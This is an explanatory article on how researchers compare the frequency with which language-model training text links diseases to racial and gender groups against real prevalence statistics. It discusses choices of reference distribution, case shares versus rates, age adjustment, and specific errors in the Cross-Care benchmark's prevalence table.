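# Comparing how training text links diseases to demographic groups with who actually has the diseases

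## Why a count of mentions cannot show bias by itself

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text. In that text, some diseases appear more often beside the name of one demographic group than another. For example, sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, may appear more often beside "Black", and hepatitis B beside "Asian". Since 2024, researchers have compared counts of these pairings with health statistics to find out whether the text accurately reflects who gets ill. A high count for one group may come from writers' habits and prejudices or from more people in that group having the disease, and the count alone can't show which.

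The method grew out of a study of a model's output. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent patients for 18 diagnoses. They compared the patients' race and gender with US estimates of who has each disease, and found that the model exaggerated real differences. The study did not show where the exaggeration came from. Later that year, in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) looked for a source in training text. They counted how often terms for the 18 diseases appeared near terms for race and gender in a large public collection of web pages, books and papers. In *Cross-Care*, an overlapping team, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), extended the count to 89 diseases and published it. They also built a benchmark around it, a standard test that others can run on their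 own models.

### How a model picks up an association

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining. Developers feed the model passages from a huge body of text (the pretraining text) and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the next word a little better each time. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, and from sources such as Wikipedia. If the words after "a patient with lupus" tend to be about a woman, the model predicts better when it gives such words a higher probability, so training pushes it to do that. The model can therefore learn to link a disease with a group without anyone writing a rule. At this stage, it learns about patients only from what writers chose to put down about them.

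The counts here are of co-occurrences, cases where two terms appear within a set distance of each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) treats co-occurrence as a probability, the frequency with which two words share a window of text, and links patterns in those probabilities to how models arrange words internally.

For simple facts, counts in the training text correlate strongly with how models process those facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) took 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital, and counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared in the same passage of the training text of OLMo, an open model. They then tested whether a simple edit to the model's internal state would change its answer, such as making it predict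 that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The edits were more successful for kinds of fact with higher average counts (correlation 0.82). In the larger of the two OLMo models, they worked consistently once the pairs had co-occurred about a thousand times on average.

But Merullo and colleagues left out associations such as the one between pilots and men, noting that the occupation does not map to "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris". The link between a disease and a group is similar, since "lupus" does not map to "woman" that way either.

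In other studies, counts predicted much less about the model. In *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how models learn to translate words, how often the two words appeared, separately and together, explained only 8.7% of the variance in when a model first got a pair right. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared a clinical language model with the frequencies in a corpus, for four words about patients' behaviour and three demographic groups. In 7 of the 12 combinations, the model's association was in the opposite direction from the corpus's. For example, "refused" was more common for Black patients in the corpus but less likely for them in the model. Neither study concerns diseases, but they are reason enough not to treat a count of the text as a measurement of the model.

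### What "bias" means when researchers count mentions

Chen and colleagues describe their subject as "representational biases". The wider literature uses the term representational harms, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes as negative or skewed representations of social groups and attributes partly to pretraining data. One such harm is erasure, and *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) includes a "lack of adequate representation" of a group's members among several definitions of it. "Skewed" and "adequate" both assume a correct amount of representation, but neither definition specifies that amount. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) complain that definitions in this field are often under-specified and that one result is invalid measurements.

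Studies that count mentions need a narrower definition of bias. In practice, they define it as a difference between a group's share of the mentions near a disease and its share in a reference distribution that the researcher chooses.

Corvi and colleagues define stereotyping as presenting a group's members as like one another and unlike other people, because of some characteristic that supposedly marks them as real members of the group. Stereotyping can be flattering, hostile or neutral. A sentence can stereotype a group while citing an accurate statistic, and in a text full of such sentences, the counts of mentions could still be in proportion to who actually has the disease.

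### Rates, shares and age

Prevalence is the proportion of a group's members who have a disease at a given time. Incidence covers only the new cases over a period. The two diverge when people live with a disease for a long time. According to Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency*, the number of people living with HIV in the United States kept rising after the late 1990s while new infections held steady, because treatment kept patients alive.

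Unlike a count of cases, both measures account for the number of people who could fall ill. The same textbook gives a hypothetical example of 1,000 flu cases in Ashland, New Hampshire, and 100,000 in New York City. These counts don't show that New Yorkers are at greater risk, because New York City has far more people.

Counts of mentions usually end up as shares of a total, and much of the confusion in this area comes from mixing up the totals:

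- A group's **population share** is its part of the whole population.
- Its **case share** is its part of all the people who have the disease.
- Its **mention share** is its part of all the group mentions that appear near the disease's name.

None of these is a rate. *Measures of Risk*, a lesson in training material from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, illustrates this with HIV deaths. HIV accounted for 0.5% of all US deaths in 2003 and 5.3% of deaths between the ages of 25 and 44, but neither figure measures the risk of dying of HIV, because the denominator is deaths, not people.

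Osteoporosis shows how prevalence and population share determine case share. Oregon State University gives a prevalence of 5.6% among American men aged 65 and over and 24.8% among women of that age. Multiplying these rates by the number of men and women in the age group gives about 1.3 million male patients and 7.0 million female patients. Women's prevalence is 4.4 times men's, so women make up 56% of the age group but 85% of the cases.

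Age complicates all this. Older people are more likely to fall ill and younger people to injure themselves, as the US National Library of Medicine points out, so two groups can differ in prevalence merely because one is older. Statisticians deal with this by age adjustment. Klein and Schoenborn (2001), in *Age Adjustment Using the 2000 Projected U.S. Population*, define the adjusted rate as a weighted average of the rates at each age:

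adjusted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ is the group's rate in the first age band, and w₁ is that band's share of a standard population, which is the same for every group compared. The result is the rate the group would have if its age structure matched the standard. Hispanic Americans are a young population, so their adjusted rates for conditions of later life are well above their unadjusted, or crude, rates.

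Age-adjusted rates show whether two groups would differ if they had the same mix of ages, but a group's share of actual cases has to be calculated from crude prevalence. Klein and Schoenborn's worked example concerns smoking, but the same reasoning applies to disease. Among 37.6 million US adults without a high school diploma in 1997, 30.5% smoked, or about 11.5 million people. The adjusted rate was higher, at 33.9%, because the group contained many older people, who smoked less. Multiplying the adjusted rate by the size of the group gives 12.8 million smokers, about 1.3 million too many.

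### One count, several verdicts

Suppose a population of 10,000 people has two groups. Group A makes up 80% of the population, and 1% of its members have a certain disease. Group B makes up the other 20%, and 3% of its members have the disease. Group A then has 80 patients and group B has 60. B's members are three times as likely to have the disease, but most patients belong to A, and B accounts for 43% of the 140 cases. A newspaper headline could accurately report any of these facts.

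Now suppose someone searches a large body of text and finds that group B accounts for 70% of the group mentions near the disease. The representation ratio is a group's share of mentions divided by its share in the reference, and a ratio above 1 means the group is over-represented.

| Reference | B's share in the reference | B's representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Population share | 20% | 3.5 |
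| Equal mention of both groups | 50% | 1.4 |
| Case share | 43% | 1.6 |
| Shares proportional to prevalence | 75% | 0.93 |

B's share of mentions is 3.5 times its share of the population and 1.6 times its share of the patients. In the last row the ratio drops below 1, so B is slightly under-represented. That row's reference gives B three mentions for every one of A, which matches the risk to each group's members but ignores the size of the groups. This is an odd standard, because the actual patients are not split in that ratio, but anyone who compares mention counts directly with prevalence rates is using it, perhaps without noticing.

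B's case share is 2.1 times its population share, and its mention share is 1.6 times its case share. Multiplying the two ratios (before rounding) shows that B's mention share is 3.5 times its population share. The difference in disease accounts for the factor of 2.1, so only the factor of 1.6 still needs an explanation.

Even the ratio of 1.6 does not prove that the text misdescribes the disease. Writers often leave out a patient's group when they take it for granted. Hansen and colleagues point to the "white default", the habit of assuming that a person is white unless told otherwise. If writers in the example described patients from A and B in exactly the true proportions, 57 to 43, but named the group about three times as often for patients from B, then B's share of the mentions would be roughly 70%, even though no sentence was wrong about who is ill. One could reasonably call that habit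 a bias, but it is a bias about who counts as an ordinary patient, and better health statistics would not correct it.

### Two opposite errors

A researcher who uses the wrong reference can mistake a real disparity for a stereotype. If the text had named B in 43% of group mentions, it would have matched B's share of patients exactly, but a researcher using only census figures would still have reported B at more than twice its proper share. Acting on such a report could do harm. Zack and colleagues stress that some relationships between diseases and demographic groups are real and biologically meaningful. Hansen and colleagues argue against simply removing all demographic references from training text, because a model that learns sound associations may help doctors fit care to the patient.

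The opposite error is to excuse a stereotype as fact. Group B does have more of the disease, which gives people a reason to write about B more, but this explains only the rise from 20% to 43%, not the rise from 43% to 70%. Similarly, people of African ancestry do face a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but that cannot justify GPT-4 making 97% of its invented sarcoidosis patients Black. Hansen and colleagues warn that although women are much more likely to have lupus, it is harmful for a model to treat it as a disease that only women have.

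Even when a group's share of mentions exactly matches its share of cases, the text can also mislead about the cause. For instance, poverty can make a disease more common in a group, and readers or models may mistake the resulting association for an inborn weakness.

It is also not obvious that a text should match any of these references. Hansen and colleagues say there is no clear "ideal distribution" for demographic mentions. Pacific Islanders make up 0.19% of the US population in the census figures the paper uses. A text that followed population shares would therefore name them in about two of every thousand group mentions, and a model trained on it might hardly mention them.

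## Choosing what to compare the text with

Researchers have debated which reference to use mostly in studies of jobs, where labour statistics record how many women and men do each one. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He et al., 2026) asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of the country's residents, and an equal split between two genders would give 50.0%. The models therefore over-represented women by a factor of 2.3 to 3 compared with actual chief executives, and by 1.5 to 2 compared with residents.

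Zheng and colleagues call this the "missing-target problem", because nothing in the request, the outputs or the statistics determines what the outputs should match. They call a distribution a "target" only if someone has adopted it as a standard for a stated use, though researchers can still compare outputs with other distributions. The choice of distribution has a large effect on the results. When the team compared the same 51,840 generated texts with equal shares instead of population shares, the scores moved by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

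For a text about diseases, the main candidates answer different questions:

| Reference | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | Do all groups appear equally often near the disease? |
| Population shares | Do groups appear in proportion to their size? |
| Case shares | Do groups appear in proportion to their part of the patients? |
| People's beliefs | Do the mentions match what people think about who has the disease? |
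| No fixed target | How often does each group appear, and what does a model do as a result? |

### Describing the world or setting a standard

Some of these references describe the world and others express a view of how it should look. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) discussed this difference for Google's image search in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They compared the share of women in the top images for 45 occupations with US labour statistics. The two were close, but the images slightly exaggerated the real imbalance, so jobs done mostly by men looked even more male.

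Kay and colleagues then described three ways to set the proportions but declined to choose between them. A "stereotype model" exaggerates the real imbalance, a "reality model" reproduces it, and a "balanced model" moves the proportions towards equality. Participants rated results higher when they fitted the stereotype, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to exaggerate. Reproducing reality might improve people's estimates of who does a job. Balancing the results would probably lower the ratings at first but might weaken the stereotype over time.

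van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, extended this scheme and applied it to more than 1.5 million workers invented by four language models. They separated exaggeration within particular jobs from a general surplus or shortage of a group across all jobs. The same distinction matters for diseases. A text might mention one group too often beside every disease, or it might exaggerate the real differences between diseases, and a single ratio for a single disease can't tell these apart. The team also calls labour statistics "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal", since a model that matches them can make existing inequality look natural.

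*Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) compares language models with both an even gender split and national statistics. The paper combines occupations with gendered words such as "she" or "the brothers" in template sentences, and measures the probability each model assigns to them. The normative score is the percentage of occupations that the model splits roughly evenly, with 45% to 55% for each gender. The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations whose category (mostly women, mostly men or balanced) is the same in the model as in the national statistics of France, Norway, Britain or the United States. None of the ten models scored above 19% on the normative measure, while the descriptive scores ranged from 34% to 49%.

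Touileb and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, but the descriptive one can mislead, because a model can match the statistics for a third of occupations without having learned anything about individual ones. The larger version of RoBERTa, an English model, scored 34.56% on British occupations, and all of its matches were jobs held mostly by women. It probably leaned towards women for almost every job, and so was right wherever women were the majority.

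A third kind of test fits neither description. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, define the kinds as follows:

- **Descriptive** tests ask about the world as it is and have a reasonably objective answer, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation.
- **Normative** tests ask about the world as it should be, so they depend on stated values. One existing test assumes that people who differ only in age, gender and race should have the same chance of getting a loan.
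- **Correlation** tests record associations, for example in how a model completes "The woman worked as". They leave open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

More than half of the 37 published benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed were correlation tests. By these definitions, a count of disease mentions alone is also a correlation test. It becomes a descriptive test if the researcher compares it with each group's share of cases, and a normative test if the researcher compares it with equal shares for all groups.

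In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish "empirical" references, which come from real-world data, from "ideal" ones, which people set. They see a risk in using either kind alone, because it is hard to tell whether an association is representative without real figures, and a researcher who relies only on those figures may end up endorsing society's existing biases.

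### Equal shares and population shares

The case for equal shares is strongest when a patient's group has no bearing on the condition. A model should then give the same advice to two patients with the same symptoms and test results. Equal shares also require no health statistics, so errors in those statistics can't distort the comparison. And they guarantee small groups a visible place in the text.

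However, the size of an equal share depends on how the researcher draws the categories. With two genders, each gets 50%. With the six racial groups that Hansen and colleagues counted, each would get about 17%, so Pacific Islanders would need as many mentions as White Americans, who are 57.84% of the US population. Merging two of the groups would raise the share for each of the others to 20%.

Equal shares also don't reflect real differences in disease between groups. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as deviation from a "desired distribution", which may be equal or realistic depending on the application. They consider equality undesirable in health chatbots and precision medicine, where biological differences matter. Their own tests were on occupations. The Llama and Qwen chat models showed no bias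 when compared with an equal split, but notable bias when compared with US labour statistics. For example, a model that divides every job evenly between the genders matches the equal split but misrepresents dental assistants, 92% of whom are women.

Pushing a model to treat groups equally can even make its answers less accurate. Wang, Phan and their co-authors built eight tests with 16,000 questions, half of which have a correct answer that distinguishes between groups. They then gave three of the larger models in their study four published "debiasing" prompts, which told them, for example, to avoid relying on stereotypes. In nearly every case, the models got worse at recognising the differences. For instance, a model that had correctly said that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer, when told to be fair, that neither women nor men were. The decline was larger on questions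 of value than on questions of fact, but it appeared in both. The experiments date from late 2024 and did not cover medical differences, but similar prompts could plausibly make a model deny real differences in who has a disease such as lupus.

Zheng and colleagues make the most careful argument for population shares. They argue that an invented chief executive isn't a real person, so no single character can be a mistake, and only the mix across many attempts can be criticized. In their view, the residents of the country named in the request have a claim to appear in that mix. People who currently hold the job have no special claim, unless the stated aim is accuracy about the workforce. Workforce figures reflect schooling, hiring and discrimination, and we can't tell from the figures alone which of those effects should be copied. If every resident counts equally, each group gets its population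 share, which is the same for every role.

For diseases, that last step leads to absurd results, such as requiring about half of all invented prostate cancer patients to be women. The argument still has some force where a disease has social causes. If poverty has made a disease more common in a group, case shares reflect the effects of that poverty, much as workforce figures reflect the effects of discrimination. But the patients exist and need treatment, and mentioning them less often in text would not help them.

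Population shares are more useful for the broader question of which groups medical writing discusses at all. Hansen and colleagues use them for mentions pooled across all 18 diseases, and use real disease frequencies for each disease separately. Even in the pooled comparison, a group with more illness could reasonably make up a larger share of mentions than of the population.

### Case shares and the example of clinical trials

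The simplest argument for comparing the text with case shares is that text about a disease is largely about the people who have it. If the mentions follow the real mix of patients, a reader or a model has a chance of learning who actually has the disease.

Using case shares also keeps a researcher from blaming a model for differences that exist in reality. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that a version of OLMo made 69% of its invented sarcoidosis patients Black, which is 5.7 times the Black share of the US population. But in US studies that the paper cites, about 37.6% of adults with sarcoidosis are African American, so the model's figure was only 1.8 times the case share. The excess was much larger for hepatitis B, where the model made 74% of the patients Asian, 3.5 times the case share of 21.1%.

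Medical researchers already use case shares to judge who takes part in clinical trials. Their measure is the participation-to-prevalence ratio (PPR):

PPR = group's percentage of trial participants ÷ group's percentage of people with the disease

*Reporting of Study Participant Demographic Characteristics and Demographic Representation*, a study of cancer drug trials, credits the participation-to-prevalence ratio (PPR) to Poon and colleagues and gives 0.8 to 1.2 as the accepted range for adequate representation. Lower values mean under-representation, and higher values mean over-representation. If we count mentions instead of participants, the PPR is the representation ratio with each group's share of cases as the reference.

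*Twenty years of participation of racialised groups in type 2 diabetes* treats it as a matter of equity that trial recruitment should follow the burden of disease. Recruiting this way also has a practical benefit, which Zaaijer and Groen (2026) illustrate with the sleeping drug zolpidem in *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*. US regulators lowered the recommended dose for women years after approving the drug, when studies showed that it impaired women's driving for longer than men's. A trial that enrols women in proportion to their share of patients has a better chance of catching such a difference early.

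The ratio's name can mislead readers because the denominator is a case share, not a prevalence. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* describes dividing the prevalence in a subgroup by the sum of the prevalence across the population. This gives a case share if "prevalence" means the number of patients, but if it means a rate, the calculation ignores group sizes, as in the last row of the table for groups A and B.

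The accepted range also works badly for a group with most of the cases. Women are 82% of people with osteoporosis in Zaaijer and Groen's figures, and two of the trials they examined enrolled only women. The PPR in those trials is 1.22 for women, barely above the limit, and zero for men. Among Americans aged 65 and over, women are 85% of the cases, so a text that mentioned only women would score 1.18 for women, which counts as adequate. Anyone who applies the range to text therefore has to calculate the ratio for every group.

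The parallel has limits. Trials record the sex of each participant, whereas many mentions of a disease name no group. Trial organisers can also choose whom to recruit, yet women's enrolment matched their share of the cases in only 43.5% of the 191 trial groups that Zaaijer and Groen analysed. Nobody plans the mix of mentions on the web, so a closer match there would be surprising. Zaaijer and Groen call prevalence a "pragmatic benchmark" because diagnosis and access to care affect the recorded figures.

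### What people believe

Writers put down what they believe as well as what they know, so people's beliefs may predict what a text says better than health statistics do. Comparing the text with those beliefs can help explain where an inaccuracy came from, but it can't show whether the text is accurate.

In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) ran an early test of this kind on four models. They gave the models ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They compared the models' choices with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seemed. For sentences with "he", the models' choices had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the statistics. For "she", the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46.

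*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a less artificial task, in which ten models wrote the openings of stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men were at least 80% in only 5. The models produced far more women than the labour statistics or the stereotypes would suggest. But when the researchers ranked the occupations from most female to most male, all ten models' rankings were closer to people's ratings than to the statistics. The gap was small for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54) and larger for Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.46 against 0.34).

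The researchers suspect that the surplus of women comes from the later training that developers use to improve a model's behaviour. GPT-2 XL, an older model without this training, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. If they are right, developers changed the overall number of women but left the order of the occupations much as it was. Similarly, a developer might reduce how often a model portrays patients as Black, while the model still links Black patients with sarcoidosis more than with other diseases.

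Beliefs and facts are hard to separate in these studies because people's beliefs about jobs are fairly accurate. In Kay and colleagues' study, participants' estimates of the share of women in each job accounted for about 72% of the variation in the actual shares. Both language model studies also took their ratings from a survey published in 2003, so a model that matches those ratings may be reproducing an old stereotype or an older workforce described in its training text. Applying the method to diseases would require surveying people, or doctors, about who they think has each disease.

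People's beliefs make a poor target, because outputs that match those beliefs can reinforce them. Kay and colleagues asked participants to estimate the share of women in various jobs, then two weeks later showed them image results with altered proportions and asked again. On average, the altered images accounted for about 7% of a participant's new estimate, a short-term effect of a single viewing. Kotek and colleagues add that reflecting society accurately can also do harm, since women's small share of some professions stems from barriers that once kept them out.

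### The argument that no ideal distribution exists

Hansen and colleagues think no distribution is ideal because they worry that following population shares could erase small groups, and that training could push even an accurate association, such as the one between women and lupus, to an extreme. They conclude that researchers should judge the associations by the model's purpose and by their measured effects on its output.

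A model can produce extreme output even when the proportions in its training text are correct. Suppose that nine in ten patients with a disease are women, and that the training text reflects this exactly. A model that always picks the likelier word will write about a woman every time. Van der Linden and colleagues found this pattern for jobs, where the models mostly settled on one gender per occupation, although the real workforce was mixed. Wang, Brignac and their co-authors point out that even output with correct proportions can contain harmful stereotypes.

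But in clinical use, some questions about groups have right answers. If a doctor asks a model who gets lupus, an answer that men and women are equally affected is wrong, whatever the developers intended. Epidemiological figures are also the natural standard when simulated patients stand in for a real population, for example in research, because the simulation is supposed to match that population. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared 28,800 simulated responses about mental health from four models with NHANES, a large US health survey, and found that the responses did not resemble the epidemiology of any real population.

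These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hansen and colleagues are discussing a model's training text, which may serve many purposes, while the clinical argument is about the model's output in a particular use. One can hold both that no mix of mentions is ideal for training and that a medical answer should agree with the best available figures. Hansen and colleagues also make comparisons throughout their own study, and describe the one with real prevalence as instructive but incomplete, so their argument isn't a reason to stop making them.

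### Which reference suits which use

For invented teaching cases, the right reference depends on what students are supposed to learn. If a medical school wants 100 sarcoidosis cases that show who typically has the disease in the United States, about 38 should be Black patients, matching their share of US cases. If it wants students to recognise the disease in anyone, it has good reason to include more patients from groups with few cases, and equal shares for each group may work better. Either way, the school has to judge the whole set, because proportions can't be judged from a single patient.

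A doctor making a diagnosis needs the chance that a patient from a certain group has the disease, not the case share, which is the chance that a patient with the disease belongs to that group. In the earlier example, group B had 43% of the cases, but a doctor with a patient from B would use the 3% of its members who are ill, compared with 1% in group A. The doctor would combine this figure with symptoms and test results.

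Even then, the statistic isn't enough to decide an individual case. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests models separately on factual questions about statistics and on subjective questions, where the principle is not to overgeneralise from statistics to individuals. It also proves a trade-off between its measures of factuality and fairness. The threefold difference in risk is a reason for the doctor to consider the disease sooner in a patient from group B, but not to rule it out in a patient from group A, since 80 of the 140 patients are in that group.

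Someone auditing training text usually can't assume it has a single use, because developers may train very different models on it. It makes sense to report several comparisons and explain what each one measures. Case shares show whether the text exaggerates the real differences between groups for a given disease, and population shares show which groups get the most attention across all diseases. Case shares take more work, because researchers often have to calculate them from the disease's prevalence in each group and the group's size.

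## Building the table of real prevalence

A prevalence table has a row for each disease and a column for each group. To fill it in, a researcher has to define each disease, choose a country and a period, pick a source, match the source's groups to those in the text, choose between crude and age-adjusted rates, and record how uncertain each figure is. A mistake at any step can look like bias in the text or hide bias that is there.

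Chen and colleagues set out to do this for all 89 diseases in Cross-Care. Two physicians on the team specified what to record, and medical students searched for US figures. The team ranked government and international reports first, then peer-reviewed studies that explained their methods, then other sources, such as patient groups, if these linked to a primary source that met the same standards. They preferred recent figures to older ones.

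About two-thirds of the way through the list, the team saw that the figures were not comparable. They dated from 2010 to 2023. Some covered the whole country, others a single state or institution, and some had no breakdown by race or gender. The team switched to official survey data and kept 15 diseases.

This made the table more consistent but changed what it could test. The 15 diseases are mostly common conditions that an interviewer can ask about, such as arthritis, asthma and diabetes. The table leaves out sarcoidosis, hepatitis B, HIV and tuberculosis, which are among the diseases people most readily associate with particular groups. Chen and colleagues say the figures are meant for first comparisons and for ranking the groups, not as precise statistics. But even the rankings depend on details that are easy to get wrong, and several rows contain such errors.

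### What each kind of source measures

Cross-Care's main source is the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS). Census Bureau staff interview a sample of households every year for the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of the CDC, according to the center's *Summary health statistics for U.S. adults*. In 2012, 34,525 adults answered the main adult questionnaire. For most diseases, interviewers ask whether a doctor or other health professional has told the person that they have it. The survey therefore measures diagnoses that people remember and are willing to report, and it counts anyone who is ill but undiagnosed as healthy. It also leaves out people in institutions such as nursing homes and prisons. It is of little use for rare diseases, because a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 would turn up only three or four times in a sample of that size.

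The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) adds physical examinations. Staff measure blood pressure and take blood samples, so they can find people who don't know they are ill. Examinations cost more than interviews, so the samples are smaller. Some NHANES data, such as depression scores, still come from questionnaires.

Disease registries, such as cancer registries, are meant to record every diagnosed case in a territory, so they are the best source for many diseases that are too rare for a survey. They count new diagnoses, which gives incidence directly. To get prevalence, researchers also need to know which patients are still alive. The size of each group has to come from a census.

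Medical records cover huge numbers of patients, but only those who went to the participating hospitals and clinics. PCORnet's *Interactive Population Insights*, which summarises a US network's records for 2025, includes a warning not to treat its figures as prevalence in the population. TriNetX, a company that runs a similar network, has tested its own figures. *Benchmarking Disease Prevalence in a Large Scale Electronic Health Record Data Network*, by Moore, Scranton and colleagues, compares them with figures for all Americans who seek healthcare. Even a perfect match would not show how common a disease is among people who don't seek care, and groups differ in how easily they get care and a diagnosis.

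### Defining the disease

Cross-Care's rows for arthritis, diabetes, kidney disease, liver disease and ulcers can all be traced to one table in the CDC's *Summary Health Statistics* for 2018, which reports NHIS results. With one exception, discussed below, every figure in these rows is the CDC's age-adjusted percentage converted to a rate per 10,000. The CDC's notes describe the interviewers' questions, some of which do not match Cross-Care's labels.

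The worst fit is "perforated ulcer", a medical emergency in which an ulcer has broken through the wall of the stomach or gut. Cross-Care gives its prevalence among White people as 570 per 10,000, or 5.7%. But interviewers had asked people whether a doctor had ever told them they had an ulcer of any kind, including a stomach or peptic ulcer. The 5.7% is therefore the share of White adults who have ever been diagnosed with an ulcer, perforated or not.

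In the training text, the team searched for the emergency, using "perforated ulcer" and its synonyms. These appeared near terms for White people 108 times, compared with 129,358 times for diabetes. The row therefore compares a small number of mentions of one condition with lifetime diagnoses of a much more common one. The groups may rank in the same order for both, but the survey can't show that.

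The "liver failure" row has the same problem, because the question was about "any kind of liver condition" in the previous 12 months. The arthritis row fits its label better, but the question also covered gout, lupus and fibromyalgia. For "chronic kidney disease", interviewers asked about "weak or failing kidneys" in the previous 12 months. Doctors define chronic kidney disease by test results that persist for months, and many people with abnormal results have never been told. Government researchers label this item more carefully. CDC's *Kidney Disease* calls it "diagnosed kidney disease", and *Prevalence of Multiple Chronic Conditions Among US Adults, 2018* (Boersma, Black and Ward, 2020) keeps the wording of the question.

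A definition can also change. NCHS's *Hypertension Prevalence Among Adults Aged 18 and Over* (2020) uses guidelines from 2017 that lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which put more people in the category without any change in their health. Much of the training text may predate such a change, so a researcher has to decide which definition the writers probably had in mind.

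### Choosing a country and a period

Cross-Care uses prevalence figures for the United States, but it counts mentions in the Pile, a large collection of English text from many sources that isn't limited to that country. A paper on hypertension in Nigeria adds to the count for Black people but has no bearing on US prevalence. Restricting the text to American sources would solve this but would be hard. Otherwise, some of the gap between the text and the table may come from geography.

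It makes sense to use prevalence figures from the years in which people wrote the text. The Pile dates from 2020, so a survey from 2018 is reasonable. But at least two rows come from other sources. The figures for mental illness by race are identical to those for 2021 in *You Are Not Alone*, a page from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an advocacy organisation.

The table also has a row for COVID-19, which did not exist in 2018. Every other figure in the table is a multiple of ten, as expected for figures converted from percentages with one decimal place, but the COVID-19 row has figures such as 382 and 1,313. The 1,313 is for Indigenous people, and it is implausible that 13% of them had COVID-19 at the same time. The row probably shows infections or hospital admissions over some period, which is closer to incidence than to prevalence.

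### Matching the groups

US statistics usually record race and Hispanic origin separately, so a person can be both White and Hispanic. Cross-Care treats Hispanic as an alternative to the racial categories. In the rows taken from the 2018 survey table, the White column includes White people of Hispanic origin, who also appear in the Hispanic column. The adult counts in the White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Indigenous columns add up to about 284 million, but the survey population was only 249 million. Case shares calculated from these columns would count some patients twice.

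The overlap between the White and Hispanic groups also affects the rates. According to the CDC, 8.6% of all White adults had diabetes after age adjustment, compared with 8.0% of White adults who were not Hispanic. The mental illness row includes only White people who are not Hispanic, so the White column of Cross-Care's table covers different groups in different rows.

Some groups mentioned in the text are missing from the prevalence statistics. Chen and colleagues counted terms for nonbinary people but found prevalence figures only for men and women. A researcher can still report the number of mentions for such a group but can't compare it with real prevalence.

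### Crude rates for case shares, age-adjusted rates for risk

Crude rates are suited to calculating each group's share of cases, and age-adjusted rates to comparing risk. The two can move in opposite directions, even for a whole country. According to CDC's *Respondent-reported prevalence of heart disease in adults aged 18 and over*, the crude share of American adults who reported heart disease rose from 5.9% to 6.4% between 1997 and 2019, while the age-adjusted share fell from 6.2% to 5.5%. Adults of any given age had become less likely to report heart disease, but the crude share rose because the population had aged.

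Kidney disease is far more common in old age, so the choice matters a lot for a young population such as Hispanic Americans. Weeks, of the NCHS, reports that 1.1% of adults aged 18 to 44 and 7.1% of those aged 65 and over had kidney disease in the second half of 2020.

The table below shows the number of patients in three groups that don't overlap, based on the CDC's 2018 figures. It gives the number calculated correctly with the crude rate, then the number calculated incorrectly with the age-adjusted rate.

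| Group | Adults | Crude rate | Adjusted rate | Patients | Patients, using adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 157.3 million | 2.4% | 1.9% | 3.79 million | 2.99 million |
| Black, not Hispanic | 29.1 million | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.88 million | 0.93 million |
| Hispanic | 40.7 million | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.76 million | 0.90 million |

Using the adjusted rate undercounts White patients by 800,000 and overcounts Hispanic patients by about 140,000. Among the three groups, this raises the Hispanic share of patients from 14% to 19% and lowers the White share from 70% to 62%. A text that mentioned the groups in their true proportions would then appear to underrepresent Hispanic patients.

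By the crude rates, White adults have more kidney disease than Hispanic adults, but this order reverses after adjustment, which suggests that the White excess comes from age. (Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.)

Cross-Care gives only age-adjusted rates, so nobody can calculate case shares from its table, even with the right population figures. A researcher who wants to be able to use either adjusted rates or case shares should record the crude rate, the adjusted rate and the size of each group. The CDC publishes all three side by side.

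### A zero that should have been a blank

Cross-Care gives the prevalence of chronic kidney disease among Indigenous people as 0 and ranks them last of five groups. In the CDC's table, the cell for American Indian and Alaska Native adults contains an asterisk, which the notes define as an estimate that fails the NCHS's standards of reliability. The table uses a dash for zero. The CDC therefore withheld the figure, and someone on the Cross-Care team, or a piece of software, recorded the missing value as 0.

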